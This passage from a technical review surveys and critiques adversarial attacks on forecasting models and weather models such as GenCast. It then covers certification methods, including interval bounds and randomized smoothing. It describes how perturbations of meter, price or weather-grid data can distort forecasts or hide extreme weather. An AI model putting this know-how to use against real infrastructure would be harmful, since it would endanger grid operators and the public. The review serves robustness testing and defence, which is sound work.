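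The search settings were weak. Ten steps of a tenth of the budget take a feature from the centre to the edge only if every step goes the same way. PGD also starts at a random point, so a feature that begins at −ε can get no further than zero. If the gradient's sign never changes, PGD moves features to an average of three quarters of the budget in the useful direction, while FGSM moves them all to the edge. This probably explains why PGD does worse than FGSM, a result that would otherwise suggest a fault in the gradient. More steps and a run in each direction would have improved the search with little extra computation.

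In another respect, the attack was unrealistically strong because it used information a real attacker would not have. The last window to contain v_t starts at time t, and the values it forecasts extend to time t + 191. The gradient for p_t therefore depends on true values up to 191 steps in the future, which someone falsifying a meter reading at time t could not know. The attack also needs the model's parameters. When Su and colleagues computed the perturbation on one network and applied it to the other three, the mean squared error rose by an average of 6.5% on ETT, 8.0% on Electricity and 2.1% on Traffic.

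### Attacks on a live stream

An attacker on a live stream has to choose p_t from the values seen so far and can't revise it later. In the straight-line example, an attacker who starts adding ε to every reading raises the first forecast by 2ε and later ones by only ε. To raise one particular forecast by 3ε, such as the one for the evening peak, the attacker has to lower the second-to-last reading before it by ε and raise the last by ε. A test of a live system therefore has to search over sequences of changes as well as the size of each change.

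*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies when an attacker should attack a forecasting system. The system keeps only a limited buffer of recent data, and its model is a small convolutional network that predicts the next reading. The attacker knows the model's parameters and can alter incoming data, but cannot alter the model, its training data or the system's attack detector.

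INTARG times its attacks by the width of the model's prediction interval. A second model predicts a low and a high quantile of the next value, and a calibration step adjusts the interval between them so that it contains the true value as often as intended. For an attack rate of 10%, INTARG attacks only if the current interval is at least as wide as 90% of recent ones. It then perturbs the input with FGSM or one of two multi-step versions, BIM or NI-FGSM, of which only NI-FGSM uses momentum.

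The tests used minute-by-minute electricity data from one household, with about 2.1 million records, and from 25 homes in the Austin area (the Pecan Street data), with about 500,000 records each. All features were scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the attack budget was 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. If a home's demand ranged from 0 to 10 kilowatts, even the smallest budget would allow a change of half a kilowatt, which may be more than the home uses at night.

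The baseline attack does not use the interval. In each cell, the first figure is INTARG's root mean squared error and the second is the baseline's, both calculated over only the attacked time steps.

| Data and attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, FGSM | 0.253 / 0.117 | 0.288 / 0.174 | 0.297 / 0.237 |
| Household, BIM | 0.280 / 0.129 | 0.289 / 0.203 | 0.310 / 0.287 |
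| Household, NI-FGSM | 0.295 / 0.262 | 0.353 / 0.306 | 0.393 / 0.348 |
| Pecan Street, FGSM | 0.230 / 0.098 | 0.245 / 0.130 | 0.257 / 0.161 |
| Pecan Street, BIM | 0.241 / 0.100 | 0.268 / 0.140 | 0.289 / 0.177 |
| Pecan Street, NI-FGSM | 0.242 / 0.104 | 0.269 / 0.141 | 0.290 / 0.179 |

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues conclude that selective attacks are up to 2.42 times as damaging as the baseline. The comparison doesn't support this, because it leaves out the clean error on the chosen steps. A wide interval means low confidence, but they treat it as a sign of high confidence. So INTARG acts when the next value is hardest to predict, often at peak demand, when the model would make larger errors even without an attack.

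This seems to account for much of the difference. With FGSM on the household data, tripling the budget raises INTARG's error by only 0.044, compared with 0.120 for the baseline. Extrapolating both trends to a budget of zero gives an error of about 0.23 on INTARG's chosen steps and 0.06 on the baseline's. These estimates are rough because the error may grow fastest at very small budgets. Measuring the clean error on the same steps would settle the question, as would attacking an equal number of randomly chosen steps.

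The claim that INTARG is harder to detect has a similar problem. It rests on the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected. A detector that flags half of all inputs at random scores 0.17 if 10% of the inputs are attacks and 0.67 if all of them are. The paper describes the baseline in one place as attacking every step and in another as attacking about as often as INTARG. If the baseline attacks every step, INTARG's lower scores could reflect fewer attacks.

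INTARG also doesn't specify what happens to a false reading afterwards. It describes perturbing the input at the chosen steps and leaving it clean at the others. Taken literally, this means the attacker rewrites part of the buffer for one forecast and restores it before the next. An attacker who controls a meter could not do that, because the false reading would stay in the buffer and affect later forecasts.

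### Gradients through sampled forecasts

Some forecasting models predict a probability distribution for the next value, draw a random sample from it, and feed the sample back in as if it had been observed. Repeating these steps produces one possible future, and running the whole process many times produces a distribution of futures. DeepAR, which Amazon offers in its SageMaker toolkit, works this way. An attack on the average of some statistic χ(y) of the future y, such as demand 18 hours ahead, requires the gradient of that average with respect to the perturbation, but there is usually no formula for the average.

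Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, presented what they describe as the first attack on such models. They compared two ways to estimate the gradient from L sampled futures y¹, …, yᴸ. The score-function estimator is

∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) Σ χ(yˡ) ∇ log q(yˡ | x + δ),

where q is the probability density that the model gives to a future. It changes the input so that futures with a high χ become more likely. It never differentiates the samples themselves, so it also works when they are whole numbers or categories.

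The reparametrisation estimator separates the randomness from the input. If each step predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model can draw a standard normal number η first and then compute the sample as y = μ + ησ. With the η's held fixed, the whole future becomes an ordinary differentiable function g(δ, η), and the estimator is

∇E[χ(y)] ≈ (1/L) Σ ∇χ(g(δ, ηˡ)).

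The two estimators can have very different variances, even in a two-step forecast. Suppose each new value has mean 0.9 times the previous one and standard deviation 1, the last observation is 10, and χ is the value two steps ahead. That value is 0.81(10 + δ) + 0.9η₁ + η₂, so its true gradient with respect to δ is 0.81, and the reparametrisation estimator gives exactly 0.81 for every sample. A single sample of the score-function estimator is 0.9η₁ times the sampled value, which also averages 0.81 but has a standard deviation of 7.4. Averaged over 100 samples, the score-function estimate still has the wrong sign about one time in seven.

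Subtracting the average forecast from χ before applying the score-function estimator cuts that standard deviation to about 1.5 without introducing bias. Dang-Nhu and colleagues' formula omits this correction, so their comparison may understate how well the estimator can perform. Testers will need the estimator for models whose samples have no derivative, such as those that forecast by choosing a bin.

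The reparametrisation estimator was clearly better in the experiments. In one test, a model used 241 daily prices of an S&P 500 stock to forecast the next ten, and the attack tried to reverse the model's decision to buy or sell. The budget capped √(Σ(δᵢ/xᵢ)²), the Euclidean norm of the relative price changes. At a budget of 0.1, the reparametrisation attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. At 0.016, which allows a 1.6% change to one price or a 0.16% change to each of 100 prices, the reparametrisation attack was strong enough to make a trading strategy lose money.

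The trading result is a stress test, not a demonstration of market manipulation. The attack could alter every stock's price history, and it used each stock's true future return to set its target. Anyone who knew those returns could make money more easily by trading on them directly. The experiment also assumes that later true prices stay the same, but someone who moved today's price by trading might well move tomorrow's too.

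The electricity test used 168 hourly readings to forecast the next 24 hours, and the attack aimed to make the forecast for the 18th hour 50% too high or too low. At a budget of 1.0, it lowered the forecast by at least 20% on 70% of the test inputs. If the budget used the same relative norm as the stock test, it would allow a sizable change of 7.7% to every reading.

Yoon and colleagues extended this work in 2022 with attacks and a noise-based defence for forecasts of single series. Researchers then developed attacks on forecasts of several related series.

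### Attacks through other series

A model that forecasts many series together can use each one to predict the others, so an attacker may be able to change the forecast for one series without altering that series' history. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, used ten series to test such an indirect attack on DeepVAR, a multivariate relative of DeepAR. The attack may alter at most κ series, excluding the target series, and may change each value by no more than a fixed amount. It uses the reparametrisation estimator to push the forecast towards a chosen false value.

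The first version of the attack runs PGD on all the series and sums the absolute changes to each one. It keeps the changes to the κ series with the largest totals and resets the others, including the target series, to their original values. On electricity data with ten series, one of them the target, altering one other series raised the forecast's quantile loss by 20%, and altering five raised it by 102%.

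This search is weaker than it needs to be because PGD finds changes that work together, and the attack then deletes some of them without adjusting the rest. Running PGD again on the chosen series would be an easy improvement. With nine candidates, a tester could even try all 126 ways to choose five.

The second version learns a probability for altering each series, along with a distribution of changes, so the search can optimise the choice of series and the changes together. It usually does more damage, and with five series it raises the loss on the electricity data by 214%. But it limits the number of altered series only on average, so a single draw may alter more than κ of them, which means the comparison with the first version somewhat favours the second.

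Liu and colleagues used both versions to compare three defences. Data augmentation trains the model on noisy inputs. Randomised smoothing also averages the forecasts for many noisy copies of the input. Mini-max training trains the model against an attack that keeps adapting to it. The table gives the quantile loss on the electricity data under the second version.

| Series altered (κ) | No defence | Data augmentation | Randomised smoothing | Mini-max |
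|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

The last row understates the mini-max model's worst-case loss. κ is part of the budget, so a model's worst-case loss can't fall as κ grows. The mini-max model already reached 0.81 at κ = 3, so its worst-case loss at κ = 9 must be at least that high. If we carry forward the largest loss found for each model, the last row becomes 1.03, 0.84, 1.01 and 0.81, and mini-max training, which seemed the clear winner, is barely better than data augmentation.

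On road-traffic data, the first version of the attack sometimes improved the forecasts. With no defence, the loss fell from 0.228 to 0.215 when the attack altered three series. The attack pushes forecasts towards a false target, but the loss is computed against the true outcome, so raising a forecast that was too low can make it more accurate. Attacking in both directions and keeping the clean input as a candidate would have prevented this.

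In the motivating example, an investor buys other shares to distort the forecast for one stock. Real trades could also change that stock's true price, so the experiments represent falsified data more closely than real trading. The experiments also predate the consistency constraint, and the attack computes its perturbation from a single period of historical data.

### Weather models

Weather models trained on data forecast global weather from a grid of temperatures, winds, pressures and other variables. Google's GenCast takes two successive states of this grid and predicts the state 12 hours later, starting from random noise and removing it in 40 steps. It then feeds the result back in to forecast the next 12 hours. A two-day forecast takes 160 denoising steps, too many for an attack to differentiate through.

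Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, shorten this calculation only when computing the gradient. They use two denoising steps for each 12-hour period, one at a randomly chosen high noise level and one at a low level, so a two-day forecast needs eight steps. They draw new levels in each of the attack's 50 rounds. As with the stand-ins for broken gradients, they use the approximation only to guide the search. They measure the damage on GenCast itself, taking the median of five sampled forecasts.

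The budget limits the standard deviation of the perturbation over the globe, separately for each variable. The maximum was 0.25% of the typical difference between a short-range forecast and the state later estimated from observations. The researchers chose this limit to be less than the influence of one weather satellite among about 100. The budget limits the size of the changes, not their number, so the attack can slightly change every value on the grid, although the researchers describe it as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. The budget also does not cap the change at any single point, so one of the 65,160 grid points could in principle change by about 255 times the permitted standard deviation.

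Imgrund and colleagues chose 100 populated places and a random time in 2022 for each, then tried to produce false forecasts of extreme weather by altering the grid two days earlier. They counted weather as extreme if its deviation from the seasonal norm exceeded the 99th percentile of yearly maxima. On average, this took a perturbation of about 0.08% for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres.

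Two earlier attacks on diffusion models did much less damage. Both estimate the gradient from a single noise level. Within the same budget, neither produced extreme wind or rain, and only one produced extreme heat. The newer attack kept 59% of its effect on wind and 34% of its effect on rain when its gradient approximation was also limited to a single noise level.

The attack could also hide real extreme weather. In three case studies, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast for the target region, erased a 2006 European heat wave, and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. A forecaster would probably question the altered heat-wave forecast, which showed only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. These single examples don't show how often such an attack would succeed.

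The results are strong as a stress test of GenCast, because the errors are already very large and the worst case could be larger. The threat to real forecasts is less certain. Access to the model is a reasonable assumption because the parameters of many leading weather models are public. But the attack edits the finished grid, while someone who controls a satellite can only alter its observations, which data assimilation then combines with other observations and an earlier forecast. The attack also starts from the clean grid, which doesn't exist until the observations are in. And because forecasters update their predictions regularly, the attacker would have to keep the deception going until the event. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge the first and last of these limits, but argue that their small perturbation budget keeps the scenario realistic.

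They also tested whether a defender who knew the grid's normal variance exactly could detect the perturbations from the extra variance. The detection rate was about 3% for wind and temperature and 0.2% for rain. A test of spatial patterns might do better than this variance test, since an optimised perturbation need not look like independent noise. Deng and colleagues measure this kind of spatial disturbance for their weather attack, *FABLE*.

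A large change in the forecast doesn't by itself prove that the model is wrong about the atmosphere, because real weather is also sensitive to small changes. Running a physics-based model from the same altered grid would show how much of the response is realistic. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) also uses GenCast, but looks for physically plausible variations in the atmosphere instead of perturbations that exploit flaws in the model. Whether the response is realistic matters less when an observation has been falsified, because the actual weather hasn't changed and the false forecast is an error either way.

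## Proven upper bounds on the output change

Suppose an attack moves a power forecast by 3 megawatts, and a proof rules out any change above 4 megawatts within the same budget. The largest possible change is then between 3 and 4 megawatts. If the proof only rules out changes above 40 megawatts, the tester doesn't know whether the model is robust. A stronger attack or a tighter proof can narrow the gap.

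A certificate is a proven upper bound on how much a model's output can change when its input is perturbed. Some methods compute this bound for a fixed perturbation budget ε. Others fix a tolerance τ and return a certified radius, a budget within which the output provably changes by at most τ. When the tester knows the true outcome, the clean error plus the certified change is an upper bound on the worst-case error.

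### Bounding a small network

Take a network with one input and two rectified linear units (ReLUs) that outputs f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The clean input and output are both 0.2, and the budget is 0.5.

Interval propagation carries the range of permitted inputs through the network, one operation at a time:

1. The input x lies between −0.3 and 0.7.
2. The first unit, ReLU(x), lies between 0 and 0.7.
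3. The second unit receives −x, which lies between −0.7 and 0.3, so it outputs a value between 0 and 0.3.
4. The sum lies between 0 and 1.0.

The output can therefore rise by at most 0.8 and fall by at most 0.2. An upward attack moves x to 0.7 and raises the output by 0.5, so the largest change is between 0.5 and 0.8. Here we can calculate by hand that it is 0.5. The interval bound is too high because it adds the first unit's maximum, which requires x = 0.7, to the second unit's maximum, which requires x = −0.3.

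A linear relaxation avoids this by writing each bound as a function of x. If a unit's input z can range from l (negative) to u (positive), ReLU(z) never exceeds the line u(z − l)/(u − l). For the two units, these lines are 0.7x + 0.21 and −0.3x + 0.21. Their sum, 0.4x + 0.42, is at most 0.7 in the permitted range, so the bound on the change is 0.5, which is exact.

Relaxations are not always exact. The network h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.3) has a tent-shaped output that peaks at 0.3, and its output at x = 0.2 is 0.2. An upper bound on the output requires a lower bound on the subtracted ReLU. Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, where z is the ReLU's input. At a budget of 0.5, the best choice is λ = 0.35, which gives an upper bound of 0.42 on the output, compared with the true peak of 0.3. The table shows the largest rise in the output at this budget.

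| | V-shaped network f | Tent-shaped network h |
|---|---|---|
| Found by an upward attack (the true value) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Interval propagation | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz bound | 1.0 | 1.58 |

The last row uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change anywhere. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gives a constant of 2 for f and about 3.16 for h. Multiplying these constants by the budget of 0.5 gives upper bounds on the output change of 1 for f and about 1.58 for h.

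An exact solver removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. Each rectified unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once the solver fixes this choice for every unit, the network is linear and its maximum is easy to find. The tent has two units that can switch within the budget, so there are at most four cases. With 30 such units there could be about a billion. Solvers compute a quick bound for each case and skip those that can't exceed the best output found so far, but the running time can still grow exponentially.

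*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes interval propagation as more general and convex relaxation, which includes the linear bounds above, as usually tighter. Both need a special training loss to produce tight bounds, and both take too much time and memory for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, so they are more practical for a small tabular regression network than for a weather model. Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than the smoothing methods described next, but they support fewer architectures and often certify smaller radii.

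### Smoothing the model with noise

Randomized smoothing replaces the model with one that is easier to certify. The smoothed model g adds random noise to the input many times and averages the original model's outputs:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)],

where e is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. This requires no access to the parameters and, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out, no retraining. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), smoothing made it possible to certify classifiers for ImageNet, a large image dataset that had been out of reach for other methods.

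The certificate relies on overlap between the noisy copies of the clean input and those of the perturbed input. If the perturbation is short compared with σ, the two sets cover mostly the same region, so the average outputs of f over them can't differ much. For example, if f outputs 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, an arbitrarily small step to the left from x = 0 changes f by 1, but with σ = 0.25, a step of 0.1 changes g by only 0.155.

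A system can also return the median instead of the mean of the noisy outputs. Within an ℓ2 budget ε, this median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the noisy outputs at the clean input, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, these are roughly the 34th and 66th percentiles. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses median smoothing to certify lower and upper bounds on the scores of image-quality models.

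### Certifying an acceptance region

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, let the user choose a range of acceptable outputs. The tester runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and estimates a lower bound p on the probability that an output falls in the range. If the user requires this probability to stay above P under attack, the certified ℓ2 radius is

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

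In the worst case, all unacceptable outputs lie beyond a flat boundary in the input space and the attacker moves straight towards it. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and P = 0.9, the radius is 0.26. When P = 0.5, the formula is the same as the one for a smoothed classifier with two classes, "acceptable" and "not acceptable".

This radius applies to a single noisy run. One extreme output can pull the average of several runs out of the range, so *RS-Reg* assumes that the outputs are bounded when it certifies the average. If the assumed bounds are much wider than necessary, the average can have a smaller certified radius than a single run.

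Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues removed this assumption in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (2024). Their method sorts the noisy outputs, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest. The result must be acceptable if the number of unacceptable outputs is no larger than the number discarded from one end. Suppose that 90% of outputs are acceptable and the method draws 50:

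| Share discarded from each end | Guaranteed probability of an acceptable average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 15% | 94% |
| 20% | 99% |

Trimming also increases the certified radius. With 20% trimming, only about 85.5% of the individual outputs need to be acceptable for the trimmed average to be acceptable 90% of the time. Replacing P with 0.855 in the formula raises the radius in the earlier example from 0.26 to about 0.32.

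The method was tested on a network that estimates a camera's position from its picture, using 1,633 images from three places in Cambridge and acceptable errors of 1 or 5 metres. In all three places, trimming lowered the certified median error, which adds a penalty of 1.5 metres whenever the perturbation exceeds an image's certified radius. Some images received no positive radius, including examples with poor light, obstructions or an awkward perspective.

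The estimate of p used only 100 samples, at a low statistical confidence of 75%. Even if all 100 outputs are acceptable, the lower bound on p at that confidence is only 0.986, so the number of samples limits the radius however robust the model is.

### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank object that these methods classify every output only as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and ignore how far it moved. The α-smoothing guarantee also centres the acceptable range on the original model's prediction, although the deployed system returns the smoothed prediction. Their own certificate bounds how far the output of the smoothed model g can move from g(x).

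The simplest version needs only C, the variance of the noisy outputs f(x + e). Let w be the probability density of the noise around the perturbed input divided by its density around the clean input. The change in the smoothed prediction is then

g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[(f(x + e) − g(x))(w − 1)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √C times the standard deviation of w, which is √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1) for normal noise. Setting the product equal to τ and solving for the length of δ gives the certified radius:

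R = σ√log(1 + τ²/C).

For σ = 0.25, C = 0.04 and τ = 0.3, the ratio τ²/C is 2.25. The natural logarithm of 3.25 is about 1.18 and its square root is about 1.09, so R is about 0.27.

The gradient of g can enlarge this radius. If G is the length of that gradient, the largest change within a radius R becomes

G·R + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The first term is the change along the known slope, and the second allows for whatever variation the slope doesn't explain. With the same σ, C and τ, the radii are:

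| Length of the gradient, G | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 |

The steepest gradient gives the largest radius because C = 0.04 limits G to at most 0.8. At that limit the slope explains all the variance, so the model must be linear and the radius is τ/G. Since the radius can rise or fall with G, Zhang and Frank estimate a range for G and use the value that gives the smallest radius.

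In the earlier 0-or-1 example, a step of 0.1 changes g by 0.155. The variance alone gives a bound of 0.21, and adding the gradient lowers it to 0.19.

### The comparison on rotated digits

Zhang and Frank compared the methods on a network that predicts the rotation angle of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with an average error of about 4.5 degrees. They used 100 test images, a tolerance of 10 degrees and five noise levels. Both versions of their method also used the mean prediction and the fact that angles lie between −180 and 180 degrees. The table shows each method at its best noise level. The last column gives the number of images with a radius of at least 0.15 and a smoothed prediction within 10 degrees of the truth.

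| Method | Best σ | Mean certified radius | Certified to 0.15 and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 0.06 | 0.090 | 2 of 100 |
| Variance and gradient | 0.75 | 0.210 | 95 of 100 |
| α-smoothing | 0.06 | 0.120 | 39 of 100 |

With the gradient, the method certified all 100 images and gave a larger radius than α-smoothing on 94 of them. At noise levels of 0.5 or more, α-smoothing certified no images.

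The two methods give different guarantees, however. Zhang and Frank set a "success probability" of 0.9 for both, but for α-smoothing this is the probability that a prediction is acceptable under attack, while for their own method it is the confidence that the estimated statistics support the certificate. The methods also measure the output change from different predictions. The larger radii therefore don't show that one method is better at proving the same claim.

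One result also conflicts with the theory. Extra information can't reduce a correctly computed radius, but in a separate comparison at σ = 0.06, the mean radius is 0.078 with the gradient and 0.090 without it. The error is in the safe direction, but it suggests a problem in the estimates or the numerical solution.

The radii are tiny. An ℓ2 radius of 0.21 lets an attacker change one pixel by about a fifth of the range from black to white, or each of the 784 pixels by about two grey levels out of 255.

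A second task was to estimate people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. The mean radius was 2.15 for the full method and 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing on 59 of 100 images. But the original model's average error was 6.7 years, which already exceeded the tolerance. Both methods had their largest mean radius at the highest noise level, but Zhang and Frank report that more noise made the smoothed predictions less accurate.

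### What the certificate covers

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed model g. A company that certifies g but deploys the original model f has no guarantee, as the 0-or-1 example shows. Deploying g requires many runs of f for each prediction. Zhang and Frank took 5 to 10 seconds to compute a certificate for one digit on a data-centre graphics processor, using 10,000 noisy copies.

The guarantee holds for one norm. An ℓ2 radius can be converted to an ℓ∞ radius by dividing it by the square root of the number of features, which is about 1,100 for the 480 by 854 pixel colour images in the camera test. Rotating or shifting an image can change its pixels far more than any of these radii allow.

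Each certificate also applies only to the input for which the tester computed it. If 95 of 100 test inputs have a radius of at least 0.15, a similar share of new inputs from the same source probably will too, but the tester must certify each new input to be sure.

Smoothing certificates depend on estimated statistics. *RS-Reg* and α-smoothing count acceptable outputs, so they can use an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Zhang and Frank estimate a variance and a gradient, and their confidence intervals are accurate only for large samples. They acknowledge that the intervals are not strictly guaranteed to be valid at any finite sample size. In the digit experiments, they also use the estimated mean without a margin for error. By contrast, interval bounds and linear relaxations involve no sampling, so they hold with certainty if the code is correct and accounts for rounding error.

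### Attacking the smoothed model

Attacking g can check its certificate and measure the gap between the certified bound and the change the attack achieves. The tester runs PGD once to raise g and once to lower it, averaging gradients over many noise draws. Using the same draws throughout a run makes successive steps comparable, but the tester should measure the final change with fresh draws. The attack should also include the same averaging that the deployed system uses. If a system averages 100 noisy outputs with C = 0.04, its predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 even without an attack.

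Zhang and Frank attacked their smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5. For each image, they searched for the smallest radius at which PGD could move the prediction by more than 10 degrees, using five restarts and about a million model runs. On 82 images, this radius was on average 3.4 times the certified one. The true radius lies between the two. A weak attack would overestimate the true radius, although Zhang and Frank write in one passage that it would underestimate it.

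On the other 18 images, PGD found no damaging perturbation even at a radius of 5. Zhang and Frank count these as confirming the certificates. But an attacker with that budget can turn 25 pixels from black to white, so PGD may have missed one. It maximized the distance from the clean prediction, which gives no useful direction at the clean input, and Zhang and Frank don't say where the search started.

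On two images, PGD succeeded at 39% and 65% of the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error and note that 95% confidence allows about five failures in 100. If the attacks are valid, at least two certificates are false, and there may be others that PGD did not find.

The mismatch could also come from how the attack averages angles. It averages them on a circle, so −175 and 175 degrees average to 180, whereas the certificate treats angles as ordinary numbers, so the same two angles average to 0. For predictions near 180 degrees, the attack and the certificate may therefore apply to different smoothed models. Repeating both with the same kind of average and fresh noise would show whether the two certificates were wrong.

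### Does certification make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that it does not yet do so. They write mainly about classifiers, but their central point, that a certificate shows a prediction is stable and not that it is correct, also applies to regression. A model that returns the same number for every input has C = 0 and an unlimited certified radius. If someone has already falsified a meter reading, the system may certify the resulting false forecast.

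They also warn that only trusted users should see the certificates, because an attacker could use them to rule out places where damaging perturbations cannot be. This concern seems weaker if the attacker knows the model, as is usually assumed, because the attacker can then compute the certificate too. They worry more broadly that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections, a result they call "security theater".

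Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee still improves security, but they think false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They also consider the objection that certification research is meant for technical users, who understand its limits, and answer that people without that knowledge will also rely on the results as the methods spread.

The first reply is more convincing for testing than for deployment. A tester usually knows the true outcomes and has reason to trust the test inputs, so the clean error shows whether a stable prediction is also accurate. A deployed system receives inputs that someone may already have altered, and it has no true outcome to compare with its prediction.
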